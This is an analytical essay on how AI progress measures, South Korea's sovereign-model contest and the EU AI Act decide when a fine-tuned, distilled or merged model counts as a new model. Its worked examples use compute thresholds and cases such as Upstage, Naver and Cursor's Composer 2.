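Versions and reasoning settings can appear as separate entries. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have capability scores of 1.81 and 1.97. The gap equals about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, which the paper estimates at 0.55 units a year. The paper also converts these scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. By that conversion, the later version could handle tasks about 80% longer, so counting both versions as one model would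 hide a substantial improvement.

The method does not adjust for shared ancestry. Ho and colleagues note a similar problem with benchmarks, where splitting one test into two would double its influence. Two near-identical models would likewise have twice the influence of one on the estimated difficulty of the tests they took.

Artificial Analysis, which averages about ten benchmarks into an index, also lists reasoning settings separately. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it. A developer whose fine-tuned version scored 46 could report a gain of 5 points over the lower score or a loss of 4 against the higher one.

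Arena gives each dated version of a model its own rating and may retire an older version when a newer one in the same series appears. It also lets the developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Its ratings therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, not to the weights alone.

Researchers often fit a trend only to models that set a record when they came out, as Ho and colleagues did to get their trend of 0.55 units a year. Weaker derivatives then have no direct effect on the trend, even if there are dozens of them. But a derived model that sets a record counts as a full new point, even if most of its score comes from its base model. Record scores are also more likely than average ones to be partly due to luck.

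### Whose compute counts in a trend?

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Distilled models complicate this measure because a student model may need little training compute of its own after its teacher has used a great deal.

Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score. A year later, a student model reaches the same score with only 5 units of its own training compute. It was distilled from a teacher that took 200 units to train and has ten students.

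| Compute counted for the student | Total | Apparent change in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own training | 5 | 20 times less |
| Its own training and a tenth of the teacher's | 25 | 4 times less |
| Its own training and all of the teacher's | 205 | about twice as much |

The lowest total, which leaves out the teacher's compute, is right for a developer who can already use the teacher. Someone who wants to know how much compute it would take to reach that score without any earlier models should include the teacher's. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is a compromise, but each student's total then changes whenever another student is added.

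Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to relate ability to the compute of the final training run. They fitted

capability = *k* log(compute) + *b*

The number *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, that factor is about 6.

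With the distilled models put back, the estimate became about 5 times a year. Adding these models, which take little compute to train, did not make progress look faster, possibly because the main estimate follows the most capable models and many of the distilled ones were smaller, weaker versions of these. Including them also changed the estimate of *k*, because a Qwen family could now be included.

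A second measure follows the models with the best methods for their compute. Distilled models trained with little compute should matter more here, but they again made little difference. With *k* taken from the original Llama family, the estimate rose only from 8 to 9 times a year. It stayed at 4 with *k* from Llama 2 and at 30 with *k* from Llama 3.1. The choice of model family for estimating *k* mattered far more than whether the data included distilled models.

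This doesn't prove that distillation has little effect on the trend. Developers often don't disclose its use, so some models that remained in the main estimate may be distilled. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

A later estimate that includes distilled models is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

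The author sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of how quickly others catch up, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That seems right for this question, as long as those models remain available. If companies restricted access to them, the past rate of catching up might no longer be a good guide to the future rate.

Distillation can't explain the whole difference between 6 and 60, since the two studies also used different scores, models and ways of fitting a trend. A critic first attributed the higher figure to two models in the MIRI data that were trained with very large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew the claim when removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44. Other objections in the discussion seem stronger. Newer models may have more test questions in their training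 data, or more training aimed at benchmarks. Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

One of MIRI's checks compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. But *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* notes that Qwen3's documentation mentions distillation, and reports finding no such mention for earlier Qwen models. If the smaller Qwen3 model was distilled from a teacher, the apparent tenfold saving is overstated, because the comparison leaves out the teacher's compute.

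*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three slower estimates, which imply a roughly 3- or 4-fold fall per year. One uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Price reflects the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, so this estimate measures a different kind of efficiency and need not agree with the others.

### The gap between open and closed models

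People often express the gap between open and closed models in months. If a closed model reaches a score in January and an open one reaches it in July, the gap is six months. The gap is useful for measuring how soon anyone can download a model with a given ability, which matters for competition and misuse.

When an open model matches a closed one six months later, the gap doesn't show how long the open model's developer would have needed alone. The developer may have trained on the closed model's answers, and the dispute over Chinese models is partly about how much this contributed. Even without distillation, a follower knows that the goal is achievable and may have read about the methods. If such help never slows anyone down, the developer would have needed at least six months without it, but it could have taken seven months or several years.

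The gap between open and closed models also depends on which models people compare. Thousands of open derivatives have many more chances to produce a lucky top score than a few closed models do, which makes the gap look smaller. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. If so, the gap in what the two sides can build is larger than the gap between their released models.

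The definition of "open" can change a result several-fold. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of Arena's data, and that models with only their weights public, which they counted separately, received 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%, which included models such as Llama and Gemma.

A derived model can belong to both sides of a comparison between open and closed models. If a chart lists Composer 2 as closed, for example, its whole score counts toward the closed side, including the part that came from the open weights of Kimi K2.5.

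## How did South Korea judge which models were built from scratch?

South Korea's science ministry had to decide which models counted as built from scratch because it was giving computing power to companies that build their own. In 2025 it launched a project, known in Korean as Dokpamo, to develop domestic foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products can build on. The government wanted the country to depend less on American and Chinese models, and it aimed for domestic models that perform 95% as well as the world's leading ones.

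The project is a knockout contest. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. According to Digital Today, the ministry planned to cut the field to four in January 2026, three in June and two in December. The surviving teams get data and access to Nvidia B200 processors. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that the allocation was about 500 processors in late 2025 and was planned to reach 1,000 in late 2026, at a cost of 40 billion won for each remaining team.

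The ministry's guidance required a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. If Alder were American, a Korean Alder-Math would not qualify, however well it performed.

This rule is clear when a team starts from one foreign model, but less clear when it assembles a model from several parts. In early January, The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* quoted a ministry official who acknowledged that "where an AI model begins is an abstract concept with varying opinions." The official added that there was no global standard for "from scratch", and the ministry had set no specific criteria of its own. The first evaluation was about a week away, and critics had already accused three of the five teams of borrowing.

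### Upstage and the normalisation weights

Upstage was accused of building its whole model, Solar Open 100B, from an existing one. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, compared Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI). According to KoreaTechDesk, he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights and suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned the Chinese model.

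LayerNorm layers keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range. Each has a list of multipliers, called weights, which typically all start at 1. Training moves them up or down, but most stay positive, so the lists from two models point in a similar direction even if the models are unrelated. Most other weights aren't biased towards positive values.

If two independent lists have the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ, then

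cosine ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

When the multipliers average 1, a standard deviation of about 0.18 is enough to give 96.8%. Ko's figure could therefore come from two models whose multipliers had changed independently.

The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average first. Suppose one model's multipliers are 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and another's are 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Their cosine is 0.96, but their Pearson correlation is 0, because knowing whether one model's multiplier is high doesn't help predict whether the other's is.

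Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a public session in Seoul on January 2. He said such weights look alike in any models with this general architecture, and compared Ko's argument to calling one English dictionary a copy of another because both use the same alphabet. Upstage had also calculated Pearson correlations and reported no shared pattern. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism.

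Upstage's claim that only 0.0004% of its weights matched GLM's is less convincing. Fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly, so if the figure is the share of identical values, it could also be low for a model that was derived from GLM.

The training records were better evidence. Kim Sung-hoon showed logs and checkpoints from a run that he said had started with random weights. The model's error was high at first and fell gradually, while its score on MMLU rose. A fine-tuned copy of GLM would normally have started with a low error.

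Ko apologised, but the ministry still put Upstage through a further check. A panel of ten outside experts examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs. It concluded that Upstage had designed and trained its own model, although evaluators criticised the company for not properly crediting open-source work.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

Naver did not deny using weights from Alibaba's Qwen for the vision encoder in its model HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that the language model can process. The press reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two encoders' weights, and Naver's technical report named Qwen as the source.

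Naver argued that the encoder was a replaceable tool, comparing the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve. It said it had its own vision technology but had chosen a proven, standard component for stability. Critics replied that an encoder also selects which visual details matter, so it does some of the language model's work. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder accounted for about 12% of the model's parameters.

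On January 15, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver had passed the benchmark tests but failed on originality. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that a team using an open model should have made demonstrable efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with data it had secured itself.

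The process was open to criticism because the ministry had admitted a week earlier that it had no specific criteria. In its defence, the ministry said its guidelines contained examples, that it had explained the requirement at information sessions, and that Naver had never asked about encoders. Naver sent an explanation saying that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because the evaluation had already begun. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for the place the ministry then reopened.

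Choi Byung-ho, who directs an AI institute at Korea University, thought that Naver's model did not fit the call for proposals, but he attributed this to a strategic mistake rather than a lack of skill. That seems right. Naver was the only one of the five teams to present a model that handled text, images and sound. A rival that submitted a text-only model did not need a vision encoder, so it could not fail because of one.

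### One component

Ryu described the standard in two ways. In the briefing transcript published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said the problem was that Naver had used the encoder's weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. That could mean a little further training would have made the encoder acceptable. But he also said that teams had to initialise the weights and train them from there, which would rule out even an extensively fine-tuned encoder.

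The stricter version fits the project better. A team can't qualify by fine-tuning a foreign language model, so it would be odd if fine-tuning a foreign encoder were enough. The difference may have mattered in Naver's case, because Digital Today described the encoder's weights as fine-tuned, not frozen. The reported similarity of 99.51% is consistent with some further training, but it could also be below 100% because Naver's encoder was compared with the wrong version of Qwen's.

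The ministry did not announce how much of a model a team could safely inherit, whereas European Union guidelines use a threshold based on compute. A limit on inherited parameters would be easy to apply but would not measure dependence well. A model doesn't use its image encoder to answer a text question, but it can't answer a question about a photograph without it, whether the encoder holds 12% of the parameters or 1%.

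A more informative test would have been to install Naver's own encoder and rerun the same image tests. If the score had fallen from 70 to 68, the claim that the part was replaceable would look strong, while a fall to 40 would show that Naver still relied heavily on Alibaba's training. Whatever the result, Naver still wouldn't have trained the submitted model from scratch.

### Architecture and data

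The ministry was more lenient about copied designs. The Korea Times reports that the ministry's technical standard called for self-developed architectures, data and learning processes, even when teams used open-source tools. A strict reading would exclude a team that copied another model's architecture and trained it from random weights. But nearly all language models share the same basic design, and some people in the industry objected to treating a borrowed architecture as a violation.

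No company was disqualified because its model resembled another. Critics had pointed out similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a DeepSeek model, which the company said came from code for running the model. Ryu said that both SK Telecom and Upstage met the requirements for design and training. He treated their missing references as an ethical shortcoming for which evaluators could deduct points.

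Models trained on text written by foreign models are harder to judge. A Korean team could start from random weights, train on millions of answers from Qwen or GPT, and pass a test based only on weights. It could also train a new vision encoder to reproduce the outputs of Alibaba's. The requirement that teams use data they have "secured independently" might exclude this, or it might only mean that they must obtain the data lawfully and by their own efforts. Reporters at the January briefing asked several questions about encoders but none about synthetic data.

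The rule is therefore stricter about borrowed weights than about distillation. Naver failed because of a component whose weights it had openly borrowed, while a team that had distilled much more ability from a foreign model might have passed. A ban on training with any text generated by foreign models would be hard to apply because ordinary web pages now contain so much of it. It would be more practical to require teams to declare any text they had deliberately generated with another model.

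Checking such a declaration would require access to the training data, as a dispute in the second round illustrates. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, reports claims that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams with data and methods for raising scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. But someone in the industry pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and can't determine from them what the model was trained on.

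### Control or experience

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the project should focus on whether a country has the rights and control to modify and run a model independently, rather than on training from scratch. By that standard, Naver's encoder might have been acceptable, since the ministry agreed that it had no licensing problem. The Asia Business Daily suggested that Alibaba might change its licence, but a team could guard against that by checking whether the licence for its existing copy can be revoked.

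Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the decision, arguing that models meant for essential national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. But he also wanted the government to make its criteria as specific as possible.

Ryu encouraged teams to use open source, but his own reason for the rule was that he did not want them "free-riding on someone else's training experience". This is a better argument than licensing, because if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Naver could keep using the encoder it already had but would need people who knew how to train the next one. However, Naver said it could already train an encoder, and the rule tested only whether it had done so for this model.

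### The second round

After January, the ministry promised to score teams on how much of the training they had done themselves. By June, it was clarifying its guidelines and had consulted the industry to prevent further disputes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* In late July, *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* (유, 2026) reported plans to use separate originality indicators and to grade how closely each team had followed the from-scratch principle.

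Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, reports that experts checked whether each model met a minimum standard of originality, and gave points for strategy and technology, results, and wider impact. Originality was not listed separately in the final scores. It may have influenced the points for technology, but otherwise it seems to have been pass or fail.

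Motif Technologies, a startup with about 30 employees, had taken the vacant place through a new open call. Its model, Motif 3, scored by far the highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, but the ministry eliminated it on August 18.

| Team | Artificial Analysis index (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | AI startup heads (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
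| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Ryu attributed the result to usability and praised Motif's design as highly original, so Motif, unlike Naver, was not eliminated over originality. A different scoring formula would have eliminated LG instead. The ministry divided each index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about 4 points. If it had given the top model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished with about 79 points and LG with about 77.5. The ministry said it had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand and that none had objected to the final version.

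Motif filed a formal objection, asking for the detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert evaluation. It also asked whether users had known which company made each model, since a famous name could have influenced them. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif was seeking transparency rather than a place in the third round. The ministry released the scores the same day and promised a decision on the objection within 15 days. By then, it had moved the choice of the final two teams to February 2027 and was considering restructuring the contest.

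The second round's originality check examined how each team had designed and trained its model, while the startup heads rated websites that the teams had built around their models. A good interface could therefore raise a model's score without any change to its weights. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, suggested in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) that evaluators record exactly which model version and surrounding system they tested, so that others can check the result.

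## When does the law treat a derived model as new?

South Korea's ministry judged originality to decide who would receive computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, a similar judgement determines who has legal duties, and companies have to make it themselves whenever they adapt someone else's model. The Act places these duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. It recognises that companies may fine-tune models "into new models", but doesn't specify when doing so makes a company a provider too.

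The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test. The Commission approved the draft in July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that November as C(2025) 7719. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. A model that can only transcribe speech is an exception, however much compute its training took. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk,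 meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025).

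### One lifecycle for each provider

The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider, or a contractor acting on its behalf, later does to the model, both before and after release.

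If Alder's own developer had made Alder-Math, Alder-Chat and Alder-Blend, the law would therefore treat all four as one model. The developer would have to update its documentation with each release. If Alder posed systemic risk, the developer would also have to keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks before important decisions.

It is less clear what counts as a second large pretraining run. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens, which is more than many models see in all of their pretraining. The Commission describes a large pretraining run as the "foundational" one that builds a model's general abilities. The extra training started from an existing base model, so it could be a later stage of the same model, but a run of that size might also build general abilities.

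BioDiritto reads the guidelines as generally keeping distillation by the same provider within the original model's lifecycle. That is straightforward if the student model starts from the provider's existing weights. But a student that starts from random weights may need its own large pretraining run, and would then seem to have its own lifecycle, even if all its training text came from the older model.

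### When another company becomes a provider

A company that changes somebody else's model is a downstream modifier. The European Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign is that

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if the number of weights stays the same, a third of the compute means about a third of the tokens. If Alder's developer pretrained it on 12 trillion tokens, another company would reach the one-third threshold by training it on 4 trillion more, whether Alder had 7 billion or 70 billion weights. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed amount of compute would allow much less training on a large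 model than on a small one.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. For an original model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and isn't classed as a systemic risk, the usual threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the fixed one is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the compute figure or estimate it from the model's size and training data.

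A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data they added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for assessing and reducing that risk.

The same training can therefore count differently depending on who does it. If Alder's developer uses half of Alder's original training compute to make Alder-Math, there is still one model and one provider. If another company does the same work, there are two providers. If that company uses only a quarter of the original compute, it normally has no duties as a provider of the model.

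This makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility than as a test of whether two sets of weights are the same model. Alder's developer already has duties that cover its later work, so calling Alder-Math a new model might add little except paperwork. But when an outside company makes a large change, nobody has a duty to describe or assess that change unless the law gives that duty to the outside company. The Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter the systemic risk.

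The one-third test is less suited to a chain of modifications. Suppose Alder took 90 units of compute, and three unrelated companies modify it in sequence, each adding 25 units to the previous version. Together they add 75 units, or 83% of the original compute, but each stays below a third. The guidelines compare one modification with the original model and have no rule for adding up several companies' work. The third company's model might still differ significantly from Alder, but it would be hard to say which company made the significant change.

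### The April draft

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office consulted the public on an earlier approach. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* also treated the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle, but a provider's own later work could produce a distinct model if that work used enough compute.

| Situation | April draft | July guidelines |
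| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Provider makes a large change to its own model | distinct model above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | same model |
| Another company changes the model | provider above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | provider above a third of the original's compute |
| Another company changes a model with systemic risk | provider of a model with systemic risk above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | provider of a model with systemic risk above a third of the original's compute |

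The draft would have treated far more modifiers as providers. A company would reach its threshold of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by training a 7-billion-weight model on about 71 billion tokens, or a 70-billion-weight model on about 7 billion. Under the July test, if the original developer had used 15 trillion tokens, the company could train either model on about 5 trillion before becoming a provider. The AI Office thought few modifications would meet even the draft's threshold, but expected the number to grow.

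The draft would have required a provider to prepare separate documentation and a separate risk assessment for each of its own distinct models. Under the final rule, a company can keep training one set of weights for years and release the results under new names, and the law still treats them as a single model. The company must keep its documentation up to date, so the information should exist. But separate documents would have made it easier to tell which tests applied to which release, which outsiders might have found useful.

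### Which compute counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways for these tests. For a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and for models that do, it counts cumulative compute, which covers more of the work that contributed to the model's abilities.

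| Compute | Part of the cumulative total? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's weights | yes |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merged or started from | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | no |
| Training a teacher for distillation | no |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | no |
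| Safety tests and exploratory research | no |

The effect on distillation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Birch has 100 billion weights and its developer pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute for large language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Birch therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text needs only about a third as many operations per token as training, so the factor is 2 instead of 6.

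The university group uses Birch to generate 40 billion tokens of answers, keeps the best 4 billion, and trains Alder, which has 7 billion weights, on them. Generating the answers took 2 × 100 billion × 40 billion, or 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on them took about 1.7 × 10²⁰. The cumulative total for Alder-Think includes both amounts and Alder's own pretraining, but not Birch's pretraining, which took more than 700 times as much compute as generating the answers and training on them combined.

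If someone had already published the same answers online, the distillation would add only 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost 50 times less, even though the student would be identical. The Commission doesn't count public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. Private synthetic data can also be hard to count because, as the AI Office noted in April, a developer who buys it may not know how many samples the seller discarded. The office proposed accepting reasonable estimates.

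Like South Korea's rule, this accounting treats inherited weights more strictly than inherited text. If the group had started from Birch's weights, all 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have counted.

For merges, the guidelines include the compute used to train all the merged models, but they don't explain how to count a shared ancestor. Suppose training Alder took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Alder-Math and Alder-Chat each took another 0.5 × 10²⁴. Adding the two parents' full totals gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ for Alder-Blend, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Counting Alder's pretraining once gives 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below it. The second figure seems right, because the pretraining happened only once. Otherwise, a merge of twelve lightly trained variants of one base could appear to have used about twelve times as much compute as it did.

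The hobbyist who made Alder-Blend did no training, so the one-third test would seem to count the modification as zero. One could instead treat Alder-Blend as Alder-Math modified with Alder-Chat's fine-tuning, but the compute for that fine-tuning equals only 6% of the 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into Alder-Math, still far below a third.

### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare public example of a modification that may be large enough to pass the test. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that its base, Kimi K2.5, accounts for a quarter of the compute. If so, Cursor's own training used three times the base's compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold.

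The result depends on which of Kimi K2.5's two pretraining runs Robinson included. Each token passes through only 32 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion weights, Cursor reports. The continued pretraining on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.04 trillion weights would give a figure more than 30 times as high. The July guidelines define *P* as the total number of weights, but they give the formula only for some dense models, in which every weight processes every token. The April draft specified active weights, which is the right choice for estimating how many operations a model like this one performs.

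If the earlier pretraining of Kimi-K2-Base took the same amount of compute again, the base would total 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's share would then depend on what the quarter refers to.

| Base compute in Robinson's quarter | Cursor's training | Base and Cursor together | Cursor's training compared with the one-third mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining only | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 times |
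| Both pretraining runs | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 times |

Both rows are well above the one-third mark, and both totals exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower total may not be safely above it, because the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in providers' own estimates, and a figure 30% smaller would be almost exactly at the threshold. On the other hand, these sums leave out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data.

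The one-quarter figure is uncertain because eWeek and The Decoder reported it differently, and Robinson may have meant operations, chip-hours or money. Cursor did its continued pretraining in a low-precision number format on recent Nvidia chips, which can perform more operations per hour than older ones. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so a quarter of the chip-hours may not be a quarter of the FLOP.

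Some of the compute used in reinforcement learning might not count. If Kimi K2.5 doesn't pose systemic risk, the narrower definition applies, and one could argue that generating the model's attempts at each task doesn't directly contribute to updating its weights. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if this excluded about 78% of the compute it counted in the table's first row, or 89% in the second. If Cursor trained on most of what the model generated, generation would account for only about a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning. Its share could be much larger if Robinson was counting chip-hours, since generating text usually uses chips less efficiently.

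The legal test is whether the model changed significantly, and even a modification nine times the indicative threshold doesn't settle that. Composer 2's training focused on code, and the model improved greatly on Cursor's own benchmark but less on a public one. It may have become better at programming but less general. The Commission hasn't said how large a change in test scores would be significant, or whether a gain in one field is enough.

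Cursor might also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. In an earlier draft, the AI Office listed a model trained only on code as one that could fall outside the rules. The July guidelines omit that example and include code in their definition of text. The example also wouldn't fit Composer 2 well, because Composer 2 started from a general model and searches the web, writes plans and answers questions.

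The European Commission also says that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training and hosting platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor is the most obvious candidate for the modifier because it designed the training and sells the model under its own name, but the public statements don't show what control each company had over the weights.

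If Cursor is the provider, Composer 2 wouldn't inherit systemic-risk status from Kimi K2.5, which is below 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate above. Under the April draft, a modifier who took the combined training compute past 10²⁵ FLOP would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, provided it could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. The final guidelines omit this rule from their section on modifiers, but they count the training behind existing weights toward a model's cumulative compute, and the Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model above the threshold. A modifier who passes the threshold would therefore probably still become the provider of a model with systemic risk, though it may try to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

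### American definitions

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that explicitly distinguished new models from derived ones, but the governor vetoed it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the bill as covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

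A copy with less fine-tuning was only a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy or one combined with other software. Alder-Math in a new harness would therefore have been a derivative of Alder, if Alder was large enough for the bill to cover. The threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the smallest covered model's compute, close to the EU's one third. But the threshold was a fixed amount, so it would have been only 10% of the original's compute for a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

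California enacted a different law, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law has no separate test for the size of the modification. Read literally, it could treat a company that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model as the developer of a frontier model, although the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the estimates above, Composer 2 took less than a quarter of 10²⁶ operations.

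The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. A company could have had duties because of its model's teacher, even if the student's own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training when it calculates a student's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 under an agreement to amend it, so the June wording isn't a reliable guide to developers' current duties.

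### How well compute marks the boundary

The main objection to all these rules is that a little training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight R1 student gained about 30 points on a mathematics contest after fine-tuning on 4.3 billion tokens. Even three passes through that data come to only 13 billion tokens. Under the one-third test, the student would count as new only if its base model had trained on fewer than 39 billion tokens. The language models whose token counts the European Commission gives as examples trained on between 3 and 36 trillion. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would be less than half a percent of the lowest figure.

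Pistillo and Villalobos raised the same general problem before the guidelines appeared. Fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging a trained model and using more compute on each answer can all improve abilities without a matching increase in the training compute that regulators count. They cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without making their models any safer. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he also questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute instead of its risks.

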